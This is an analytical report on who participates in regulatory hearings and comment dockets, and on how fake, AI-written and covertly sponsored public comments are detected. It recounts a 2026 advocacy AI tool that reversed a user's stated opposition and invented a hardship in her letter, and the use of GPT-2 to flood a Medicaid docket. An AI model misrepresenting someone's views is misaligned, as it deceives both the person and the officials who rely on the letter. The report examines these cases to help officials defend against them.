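Most speakers at the Charleston hearing opposed the repeal even though it was held in one of the two coal regions, so a hearing's location does not by itself decide what officials hear. The environmental group NRDC, which opposed the repeal, counted almost 200 speakers against it and just under 50 in favour in *The Real Lowdown*. VICE News estimated that over 250 people spoke and only about 30 supported the repeal, judging partly by their affiliations. If either count is right, between 80% and 88% of speakers opposed the repeal. *EPA hears worries about climate in heart of coal country* (Raby and Biesecker, 2017) describes one opponent, a retired miner with more than four decades of experience, warning officials about climate change.

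Supporters of the plan were also prominent in Kansas City and San Francisco, according to the environmental news site Grist. In Gillette, near large mines that produce about 40% of the country's coal, more than 200 people attended and opponents outnumbered supporters, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

Organised groups probably explain much of the difference between the two coal towns. EPA had scheduled no other hearings when it held the one in Charleston, so national groups had good reason to send people there. Moms Clean Air Force, which campaigns against air pollution, brought members from seven states. The Sierra Club's *Statement on EPA’s Clean Power Plan hearing and widespread support* (2017) describes a second "hearing" that supporters of the plan held across the river, with transcripts to be delivered to EPA.

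The coal industry organised as well. The mining company Murray Energy had four speaking slots in Charleston, as many as the Sierra Club, according to The State Journal's *EPA expects 271 people to speak on Clean Power Plan repeal*. About 30 miners in work clothes sat in the audience. The company's chief executive denied having asked them to come, but one miner told a reporter that the chief executive had, according to Utility Dive. The mine workers' union had not asked its members to volunteer as speakers. A hearing in coal country therefore doesn't automatically draw large numbers of coal workers.

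Three hearings had gone badly for the industry before the Gillette session. Emails that MapLight obtained through a public records request show that Cloud Peak Energy, a local mining company, urged people to attend and sent them talking points. Thirteen of its employees registered to speak. On the other side, the National Parks Conservation Association offered its own talking points in *Clean Power Plan Listening Session* (2018). But Gillette is far from any large city, and campaigners defending the plan had already had three other chances to speak.

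We can't separate the effect of place from that of mobilisation using these four hearings, because too much else differed between them. Charleston shows that a well-organised group can overcome an inconvenient location. Distance probably kept some of the plan's supporters away from Gillette, though nobody counted the people who stayed at home.

EPA's registration form asked speakers for a name, an affiliation, an email address and a phone number, but not a home town. Asking for one would have let officials compare residents with visitors at each hearing. If Charleston residents had mostly supported the repeal and visitors had mostly opposed it, the overall majority would have depended largely on who travelled to the hearing. Home towns would still not show whether the residents who came were typical of the area.

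### Who speaks at local planning meetings?

Researchers have measured this kind of self-selection most carefully in local government. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (*Who Participates in Local Government?*, 2019) collected the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They found 3,123 speakers across all the hearings on projects with more than one home, and matched 83% of them to the state's voter records.

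| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections in which they voted | 50% | 27% |

The researchers also checked property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but only 22% of those who spoke.

Across all 97 places, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15% supported it, with the rest neutral. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported new housing. The comparison is imperfect because a person can reasonably favour affordable housing in general and think a particular building is in the wrong place, and because the vote took place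 at least five years before the meetings. Still, a gap of around 40 percentage points is hard to explain without self-selection.

Einstein and colleagues found that older people and men were more likely to speak at meetings, but among the speakers, age and sex did not predict who opposed a project. Older homeowners who dislike new buildings and like going to meetings therefore don't fully explain why most speakers were opponents. Opponents of all kinds had a stronger reason to come than supporters did. Traffic and noise from a new building affect the neighbours, while most people who would benefit from cheaper homes gain very little from any one project, and some don't live in the town yet. An official could therefore recruit a panel of speakers with the right mix of ages and still hear mostly from opponents.

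Massachusetts law adds to the imbalance by requiring towns to send notice of these hearings to owners of land near the site, generally within 300 feet. This is fair to the neighbours, but people who might one day rent the flats get no letter.

Attendance figures can also count the same people many times. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. Among speakers they could identify in voter records, 27% had spoken at more than one meeting in the same city, and these people accounted for 62% of all appearances.

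### Does remote access change who speaks?

Martin and Venugopal adapt a simple model from research on voting. A person speaks at a meeting if:

B + D > C

Suppose people take part in a hearing when what they expect to gain by influencing the decision, plus the satisfaction of speaking up, exceeds the cost of taking part. If attending in person costs $200 in travel and lost wages, and joining online costs $20 worth of time, someone who values speaking at $500 will take part either way, and someone who values it at $5 will do neither. Remote access brings in only the people who value speaking at between $20 and $200. It could improve the balance of views if those people differ from the usual speakers, but it won't bring in people who see no point in speaking or don't know about the hearing.

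When Massachusetts towns moved their meetings online during the pandemic, researchers could test whether the format mattered. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) returned to the same 97 places and collected comments on housing from March to September 2020. They matched 798 online speakers in 76 towns to voter records. Compared with voters in general, the share of homeowners among speakers was 25 percentage points higher, the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher and the share of white people was 13 points higher. The researchers describe these gaps as very similar to those at in-person meetings. The speakers' views were also similar, with 13% of online speakers supporting new housing and 61% opposing it.

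This is good evidence that moving a meeting online doesn't fix the problem by itself. It is weaker evidence about remote access in ordinary times, because the pandemic hit renters and parents of young children especially hard, and they may have had little energy for planning meetings. Many people may not have known they could take part from home. Some projects had been under discussion since before the pandemic, so they may already have had established opponents.

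Martin and Venugopal avoid some of these difficulties by studying what happened when remote access ended. Of the 96 California cities that had let people speak live by phone or video, 61 stopped at different times between 2021 and 2024, often for administrative reasons such as an expired software contract. The researchers compared the change in each of these cities with the change over the same months in cities that had not yet stopped.

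They estimate that ending remote access reduced the number of public speakers in a city by 1.8 per meeting, from a pre-pandemic average of about 16. This estimate is too uncertain to support their summary's claim that the number of speakers fell, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from about five fewer speakers to two more. Across all the cities, they found no clear change in the speakers' age, sex, race or party.

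The average may combine opposite changes in different cities. In cities where speakers had been relatively old, their average age fell by 3.6 years after remote access ended, perhaps because people with limited mobility stopped taking part. Where speakers had been younger, their average age rose by 5.9 years, perhaps because workers could no longer join from home. The second result could more easily be due to chance. Both results depend on dividing a fairly small group of cities in two, so they are tentative and need further study.

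A different kind of online access seems to have raised participation much more in Lakewood, Colorado, where residents can read the documents and comment online during the week before a meeting. According to ICMA's *Virtual public meetings see increase in public participation*, Lakewood reported that active participation had risen by over 800%, with 100 times as many participants under 35 as before. These are the city's own figures, and the hundredfold increase may have started from a very small number. A plausible reason for the difference is that a resident who joins a three-hour meeting by video still has to sit through it, whereas a Lakewood resident can comment in ten minutes at any time of day.

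In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies consider virtual engagement when they write rules. Among other things, it advised them to accommodate people with poor internet connections, for example by letting them phone in, and to keep a public record of what participants said. The Massachusetts and California results suggest that agencies should also make an effort to tell people about the meeting and explain why it might concern them.

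### How far do these results apply to AI?

We can infer almost nothing about who would attend a hearing on frontier AI from the ages and home ownership of speakers in Boston suburbs. The reason for the imbalance among those speakers is more likely to apply to AI hearings, because a few developers would bear the burden of a reporting rule, much as neighbours bear the burden of a new building. Those developers would probably attend whatever the format.

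People at a planning meeting already live in the town, so joining online saves them a short trip. Joining a hearing on a national AI rule online could save a flight and a night in a hotel, so remote access would probably increase the number of speakers more than it did in California's cities. It would also make campaigns cheaper, since a group could supply 50 speakers in an afternoon without hiring a bus.

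Colorado held one of the most recent AI rule hearings on 26 October 2026. The rules would carry out two state laws, one on chatbot safety and one on automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They are not about frontier models. The hearing began at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and the speakers included industry groups, consumer advocates and individual consumers, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

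The state's attorney general had prepared unusually well. In August he published draft rules with specific questions and, on the most contested point, two alternative answers (National Law Review, 2026). The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision. Under the first alternative, an employer would usually have to treat a system's score as an influence if the manager saw it and the decision agreed with it. The employer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the manager had recorded a judgement before seeing the score. The second alternative would let an employer rely on evidence that a qualified manager with authority to decide had independently reviewed other substantial information.

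Because the choice was so specific, speakers could do more than say whether they liked the rules. Some argued that a system's output alone should not count as evidence of influence when an independent human review reaches the same result. Others supported the presumption in the draft. An official could usefully ask the first group how anyone would prove that a review had been independent, and the second how a careful employer could avoid being wrongly caught by the presumption.

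Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups in technology, banking and other industries also asked for changes and more time to comply. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the department did not discuss a delay at the hearing. It had already issued a revised draft on 6 October, after receiving written comments on the first one. The hearing took place nearly three weeks later, so it cannot have caused any changes in that draft. To see what the testimony changed, a researcher would have to compare the October draft with the final rules and then rule out written comments as the cause of any differences, since people could submit them until midnight on the day of the hearing.

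### Who had access to the drafting of the EU code?

Access can be unequal even when many people take part. Nearly 1,000 people joined the September 2024 opening meeting for the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts then chaired four working groups and led the drafting, and participants could comment on each draft. The companies that build the models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs.

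Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this arrangement gave large technology companies privileged access. The European Commission said it held the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to the developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants.

The Commission had a reasonable case for holding the workshops. Developers know whether a proposed test is technically possible, and a meeting of several hundred people is a poor place to work through the details. But independent researchers who can only read the minutes can't challenge a developer's answer while the drafters are still in the room. If a developer said that outside testing would take six months, an independent tester might know that it takes six weeks. The chairs could have got more from the workshops by inviting a few independent testers to each one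 and holding a separate closed session for anything confidential.

Outsiders cannot tell from the final code how much the workshops mattered. A weaker requirement in a later draft could reflect pressure from companies or a sound technical objection, and either could have come through the written comments that the same companies sent. Published reasons for each important change would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

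### What can a hearing add to written comments?

The main advantage of a hearing is that officials can ask questions. Suppose a developer testifies that each incident report takes 60 hours. An official can ask how many of those hours the company would have spent investigating the incident anyway. If the answer is 50, the reporting rule adds only 10 hours. A second developer at the same table can then say whether its experience was similar. In a written consultation, officials may not notice that the 60-hour figure is unclear until the deadline for comments has passed.

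Many hearings waste the chance to question witnesses. At the EPA's hearing in Charleston, officials could ask clarifying questions, but the notice said they would not respond to the presentations, and each speaker had only a few minutes. A better format for a technical rule would be to collect written evidence a week or two beforehand, have staff who understand it prepare questions, and give a small number of witnesses enough time to answer. Other members of the public could still speak in a separate session. Officials would have to choose the witnesses carefully, because no one on a panel of only developers would challenge the developers' answers.

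Hearings can also expose officials to experiences that rarely appear in formal submissions. Before the Gillette session, a woman described how asthma attacks had pushed her grandfather into early retirement from a coal plant. At the session, a manager at a coal company said the plan put his family's jobs at risk. Either account could alert an official to something worth investigating, but the official would need health records or employment data to find out how many people were in the same position. Officials may well remember a speaker more easily if she cries, but her crying doesn't show that the harm is widespread.

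A small turnout is just as hard to interpret as a large one. If only a dozen people came to a hearing on New York's AI reporting rules, most residents might be content with the rules, or they might never have heard of them. Officials could get some idea of which is true by surveying residents on whether they had seen the notice.

Attendance also cannot settle whether a rule is lawful. EPA repealed the Clean Power Plan in 2019, although speakers against the repeal had dominated most of its hearings. The agency concluded that the plan went beyond the powers Congress had given it, and the Supreme Court reached the same view in 2022. Senator John Barrasso had made that argument in Gillette, and it would have been equally relevant in San Francisco before an audience that disagreed.

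## How can an agency tell whether the named commenters wrote the comments?

To find out whether a comment is false, an agency has to answer three questions, and each needs its own tests.

| Question | Useful tests | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person exist? | Look up the name and address in public records; check whether email to the address arrives | Someone may have used a real person's details |
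| Did the person send or authorise the comment? | Examine the submission data; ask the person; subpoena the campaign's records | People may not reply, or may have forgotten |
| Does the comment state the person's view? | Show the person the text and ask; compare what they typed with what the agency received | People may have changed their minds since |

A template letter is genuine if the sender agreed with it, so an agency doesn't need to check whether the sender wrote it.

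The tests also have to allow for lawful anonymity. Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias, as Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, notes in *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A name that appears in no public record may be the alias of a real person who wanted privacy.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

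The best-documented false comments were sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017, when it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all lawful traffic equally. The FCC received about 22 million comments in all.

Software can find near-copies in a docket of that size by splitting each comment into overlapping three-word sequences. It then divides the number of sequences two comments share by the total number of distinct sequences across both. A 100-word letter has 98 sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share 95 of 101 distinct sequences and score 0.94. Comments written independently usually score close to zero.

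In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao grouped the comments by meaning instead of exact wording. He found 1.3 million, all in favour of repeal, that appeared to come from one template. Their phrases came in the same order, but synonyms replaced many of the words.

Open campaigns also produce similar letters, but Kao's cluster was more suspicious because its template was disguised, and an open campaign had little reason to do that. That inference is weaker now that advocacy software can write a different letter for each supporter. A group might use such software simply because it thinks officials ignore form letters.

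Submission metadata, such as the time a comment arrived, the email address on it and the account that uploaded it, can provide stronger evidence. The data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine checked large samples of email addresses from the FCC comments against a public register of data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses belonged to victims of a single breach, according to the Center for Public Integrity. If that breach had affected one in ten ordinary email users, a group of 1.9 million independent commenters would include about 190,000 victims, but this group had nearly 1.8 million. Someone most likely took the names and addresses from the stolen file.

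BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes how a woman in Oregon found a comment on the FCC's website in the name of her mother, who had never followed policy debates and barely used the web. A discovery like this can start an investigation, but it doesn't show how many other comments are false.

The New York Attorney General eventually found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), contractors for the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million of the fakes, a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million, and an unknown party submitted 1.6 million. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. The student and the unknown party supported net neutrality, so fake comments in favour of the rules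 slightly outnumbered those against them.

The student's software made up names and addresses, so officials could have identified many of his comments as fake by checking public records. That check would not have caught the comments from the industry's contractors, who used real people's identities. Investigators had to ask the people named or obtain the contractors' records to find those comments.

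The records also revealed how the campaign worked. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, hired six firms to recruit commenters with prizes such as gift cards. The coalition paid $4.2 million, or about 49 cents for each fake comment. According to internal documents reported by Fortune (2021), the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had largely ignored clear warning signs. Nobody could have worked out from the text of the comments who knew about the fraud.

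Without the known fakes, the docket would have held roughly four million comments, still from a self-selected group.

A Wall Street Journal inquiry, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake*, found that agencies other than the FCC had also received comments, both for and against regulation, that used people's names without permission. The agencies often didn't know. Knowingly making a false statement to a US agency is a federal felony, but officials have to notice a false comment before they can refer it to prosecutors.

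### Can readers or software recognise AI writing?

Investigators caught the 2017 fakes because they were relatively crude, as Schneier on Security's *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) points out. Two years later Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether people would recognise better ones. He adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to write comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Over four days in October 2019 his program submitted 1,001 comments to the federal consultation website, 55% of the 1,810 received. Weiss then told the agency which were his so that it could disregard them.

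Weiss also trained 108 people on easier examples, then asked them to tell his machine-written comments from the rest. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing at random.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 was a weak model whose text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Current models can write a long, coherent letter in any style, and can write thousands on the same theme with few phrases in common. An official is even less likely to recognise one of these letters as machine-written than Weiss's volunteers were. Software that looks for shared phrases may also fail to connect letters generated from the same instructions.

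Programs that try to detect AI writing have had trouble too. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Newer detectors may do better, but they also have to recognise text from much better models. An agency that relied on a detector with the error rate Liang found could wrongly discount many comments by non-native speakers.

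Even a good detector of AI-written text doesn't show whether the named sender approved a comment. Suppose a docket on an AI reporting rule has 10,000 comments. People used AI to help write 2,000 of them, and 100 of those 2,000 are false because the named senders never approved them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-assisted comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 1,800 + 400 = 2,200 comments. About 90 of these, or 4%, would be false. If officials threw out every flagged comment, they would lose more than 2,100 genuine ones to remove about 90 false ones.

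### Southern California's clean air rules

It can be hard to tell whether comments are genuine when nobody has subpoenaed records, as a dispute over air pollution shows. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It proposed charging manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and setting rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

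The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reports that the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the rules before the vote. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and has not said who paid for it.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them sent an email. That is close to the share of advert views that led to sign-ups for Build American AI, so the number of emails alone is not a sign of forgery.

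Other details did worry the staff. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that many emails in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address. Both details could have innocent explanations. A badly written template could contain the mistake about Nastri, and a platform may send all its users' messages through one address. The details gave staff good reason to investigate further, but did not prove that anyone had forged a comment.

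The agency's staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Clevinger suggested to the Los Angeles Times that the three might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. He also said CiviClick had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, though it offers AI tools to its clients. He would not explain how the company had identified people or produced the emails, citing confidentiality agreements. The agency said it was concerned about the emails' authenticity but had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

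Others have claimed more than the evidence supports. In a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, called the whole set a "flood of fake comments", although she correctly wrote that most of the people who replied had disavowed theirs. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the newspaper's story, came out before Clevinger's denial. Its headline presents two disputed claims as fact: that AI wrote the comments and that they changed the outcome.

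Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. But Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two members would have had to change sides to reverse the result, and nobody has shown that the emails changed two votes.

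### What five replies can establish

Five replies give a very imprecise estimate, even on generous assumptions. Suppose that the 172 people were a random sample of the named senders and that the five who replied were typical. Let p be the share of all the emails that the named senders would disavow. The chance that at least three out of five people disavow their emails is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

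If the true share of false comments is 14.7%, the chance of three or more disavowals is 2.5%, so three would be surprising if the share were any lower. If the share is 94.7%, the chance of three or fewer is also 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%, which is compatible with a campaign that was mostly genuine and with one that was almost entirely false.

The real uncertainty is even greater because neither assumption is safe. Press accounts describe the 172 people as a small sample or subset but don't report that staff drew their names at random. The 167 people who didn't reply may also have differed from the five who did. The share of false emails among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% (3 emails), if all 167 had sent theirs, to 99% (170 emails), if none had.

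The agency could have received the same replies in very different situations. Perhaps only 17 of the 172 emails were false, and three of the people whose names had been used were angry enough to reply, along with two of the 155 real senders. Or perhaps 155 were false and many of the addresses no longer worked, so only three of those people replied, along with two of the 17 real senders.

To estimate the disavowed share to within five percentage points, the agency would have needed about 377 replies from a random sample. The usual formula for the sample size is:

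n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.5 is the most cautious guess at the share, and the 0.05 is the margin of error. A small correction for a total of only 20,000 emails reduces the required sample to 377.

The agency would do better to pick 400 names at random and contact each one repeatedly by email, phone and post until nearly everyone had answered. Writing to more people in the same way would not have solved the problem. At its reply rate of 3%, the agency would have had to contact about 13,000 people to get 377 replies, and the 12,600 or so who didn't reply would have left nearly as much doubt.

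Suppose 380 of those 400 people reply and 114 disavow their comments. If the other 20 all sent theirs, 28.5% of the sampled comments are false, and if none of them did, 33.5% are. Allowing for sampling error, the agency could say that between about 24% and 38% of all the comments were false. At half an hour per person, this would take 200 hours of staff time, which is manageable for a rule that took nearly two years to write.

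Sometimes a much smaller sample is enough. If an agency picks 60 named commenters at random, reaches all of them and none denies writing the comment, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the comments are falsely attributed.

Staff should contact the sample within days of receiving the comments, because people forget, and show each person the exact text. They should ask separately whether the person approved the message and whether she agrees with it. Asking only whether she "sent a letter" could confuse someone who had clicked on a link in a text message. If someone still says she never took part, the platform may have a record of when she consented and what she saw on screen. The agency may need help from a prosecutor or attorney general to get that record.

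### Other disavowed emails

Similar complaints about air rules arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Common Sense Coalition used an advocacy platform called Speak4 to email the regional air board. The Sierra Club (2026), which supports stricter rules, describes the coalition as an industry group backed by the Bay Area Council, whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their names, including Anthony Clewis, who called his a forgery.

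These ten disavowals are stronger evidence that something went wrong than the three in Los Angeles, because ten people are less likely than three to have all forgotten. They may also cover a large share of the campaign's comments, since Nichols says it sent dozens. But reporters looking for false comments don't usually choose people at random, so ten out of several dozen isn't a reliable estimate of the share that were false.

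Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

Twenty-two California officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the CiviClick and Speak4 campaigns, according to a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. No formal investigation of the Los Angeles case had begun when Takemura wrote about it around March 2026. Without one, the public can't tell how many of the emails CiviClick had valid consent for.

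### A letter that reversed the sender's view

A comment can misstate its sender's views even if the sender is real and agreed to take part. A case from August 2026 shows how this could happen, though it involved letters about a lawsuit rather than comments on a proposed rule. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other states had sued to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. A new group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, inviting them to write to Bonta in support of the merger.

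Rachel Antell, an archival film producer who opposed the merger, described in The Contrarian what happened when she visited the group's website. The site suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER". The site's AI tool then drafted a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition. The letter also included a memory of struggling to find work, which she had never mentioned.

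Antell could read the draft before deciding whether to send it. If she had sent it without reading it, the letter would have passed most of an agency's tests, because she exists, the email address was hers, and the platform would have recorded her approval. Officials could have found the problem only by asking her what she thought or by comparing the letter with her original 14 words.

The group's spokesperson, Tanner Kelly, later told Antell that what she had found "should not have happened", according to The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*. He said the group had strengthened its safeguards, and the tool then stopped taking responses. He also objected that Antell had knowingly given a contrary answer to see how the system would react. Antell agrees she understood the campaign's purpose.

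The tool should have recognised a plain statement of opposition, whatever she intended. Her intention does matter for estimating how often the fault affected other people. Most people who follow a campaign's link probably agree with the campaign, so the tool may rarely have reversed anyone's position, but it could still have invented hardships for supporters of the merger. Antell asked the group to check its earlier letters and contact the people who had sent them, which would be the best way to find out.

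An earlier campaign by the same group, about surveillance cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee, may have collected letters only from supporters. One resident said the website generated a message to the county commission for people whose survey answers favoured the cameras, but gave opponents and undecided people no such option. If so, the commission could not have told from the letters how many visitors disagreed, even if every letter was sincere. It would have needed the answers of everyone who completed the survey.

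Neighbors for Strong Communities denies running a fake grassroots campaign and says it operates independently of Paramount, but it won't name its donors, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026).

### Why AI-assisted wording does not make a comment false

Suppose a nurse in Albany wants New York to make AI developers report incidents involving medical advice. English is her second language, so she describes two cases to an AI system in Tagalog and asks it to write a comment. She reads the result, corrects a date and submits it. The system wrote most of the words, but the comment conveys her own experience and opinion. If officials rejected it, they might not hear about the two cases from anyone else.

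The comment becomes unreliable if the system adds a third case that never happened. Even if the nurse is real and agrees with the conclusion, officials might treat the invented case as evidence. They can guard against this by asking for details of any case that would affect their decision, such as the date and the product involved. They should do the same for comments written by hand.

AI assistance makes a large number of letters harder to interpret. Officials used to have some reason to think that 500 differently worded letters reflected 500 people's separate efforts. Now one organiser can supply the argument and use software to vary the wording, and the people who send the letters may have spent only seconds on them. Their support can still be genuine, but officials should no longer take varied wording as a sign of independent thought or strong feeling.

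### California's new laws on false comments

California legislators tried to separate AI assistance from impersonation in SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with it. It also excludes AI systems from counting as members of the public under the state's laws on rulemaking, public meetings and public records.

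People may still use AI to take part on their own behalf, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. The Assembly's privacy committee proposed this protection partly for people with disabilities who might not be able to comment without it.

Critics doubted that officials could apply the original bill fairly. The First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group, warned that officials would have to ask members of the public whether they had used AI, which could discourage people from commenting. Under the final law, a person's own use of AI is generally lawful, so officials have less reason to ask about it. The law also allows agencies to use tools that check whether AI produced content. But according to the committee's analysis, the tools that AI companies must provide cover audio, images and video, which suggests they will be little help with written comments.

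The new ban on false representation applies only when someone uses AI. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI to write the Los Angeles letters, it might not have covered that campaign even if some of the letters were forged. A contractor who copied names from an old list into a form letter could cause the same harm without AI. Prosecutors would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against filing false documents with public agencies.

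A second law, AB 1736, applies regardless of the technology used. California already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from sending state officials messages in a person's name without that person's consent. The new law extends this ban to the companies and groups that employ lobbyists, and the governor signed it on 13 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections (2026). But the underlying statute covers lobbying of the legislature and state agencies, not local agencies, so it would probably not apply to emails to a regional air board. As of March 2026, state records showed only one enforcement case under the existing ban, a $2,000 fine in 2012 over a message from a coalition that did not exist.

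Agencies can prevent some false comments without waiting for prosecutors. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. Such a portal could email each commenter a copy of the comment with a link to confirm it. People whose names were used without permission would then find out while the consultation was still open, unless the sender had given a different email address. Because of that possibility, the agency would still need to contact a random sample of commenters by phone or post. It should also accept comments from people who have no email address or don't want to give their names, and count those comments separately from the confirmed ones.

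## How is hidden sponsorship of a campaign found?

To find a hidden sponsor, an investigator has to study the campaign's organiser and find out who paid for the campaign and who made its decisions. Contacting a random sample of commenters will not reveal the sponsor, because the commenters may be real and sincere and know nothing about the money.

The organization that funds a campaign may not be the one that directs it. A foundation can fund a group for years without seeing any of its letters, and a company can run a campaign that costs almost nothing because its own staff write the messages.

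| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation records | Who set up the organisation, and when | Who pays for it now; sometimes only a lawyer's name appears |
| Election and lobbying filings | Which donors or clients the group reported | Donors behind a nonprofit, and activities the law does not cover |
| Google's and Meta's advertising libraries | Who placed a political advert and roughly what it cost | Who gave the advertiser the money; an influencer's paid posts may not appear |
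| Contracts and invoices | Who paid whom, for what, and sometimes who approved the message | Little, but outsiders rarely see them without a subpoena or a leak |
| Shared staff, contractors or website code | That two groups have a connection | Whether one directs the other, since many campaigns hire the same firms |
| Participants' accounts | What the organisers told people | Who was behind the campaign, unless the participant had inside knowledge |

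### What US nonprofits do not have to disclose

"Social welfare" nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action can keep their donors' names from the public, and since 2020 they have not had to give those names to the tax authorities. Their yearly returns are public and list their total income, largest contractors and grants to other groups. But a group whose tax year is the calendar year can delay its 2026 return until November 2027, when a consultation held in 2026 will probably be over.

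Super PACs must name anyone who gives them more than $200, but the donor can be a nonprofit. If a company gives $5 million to a nonprofit and the nonprofit passes it to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may show only the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center calls for stronger disclosure rules to make such money easier to trace.

Federal lobbying law covers direct contact with officials, but not campaigns that urge the public to write to them. It also does not count a comment filed in response to an agency's published notice as lobbying contact. A company could therefore pay for thousands of letters to a docket without reporting the campaign as lobbying.

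### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The best-documented AI case of 2026 concerned support for a California child safety measure rather than opposition to a frontier AI rule. It began after Governor Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill in October 2025. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with strict rules, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law.

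In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that the act would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent child safety audits and stop targeting adverts at children. The merged version dropped Common Sense's proposal to keep minors off chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

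OpenAI was open about its role at this stage. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the measure jointly with the company on 9 January. *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, in The News International, repeated a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would commit at least $10 million. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the campaign committee on 8 January, according to *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a VPN company's blog post that retells a San Francisco Standard investigation.

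California requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its own. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing that the company's Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January, therefore lists the "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI".

The campaign told child safety groups much less. In February its emails described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. The campaign then put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March its public affairs firms asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety, and Zukas writes that OpenAI's name no longer appeared even in small print.

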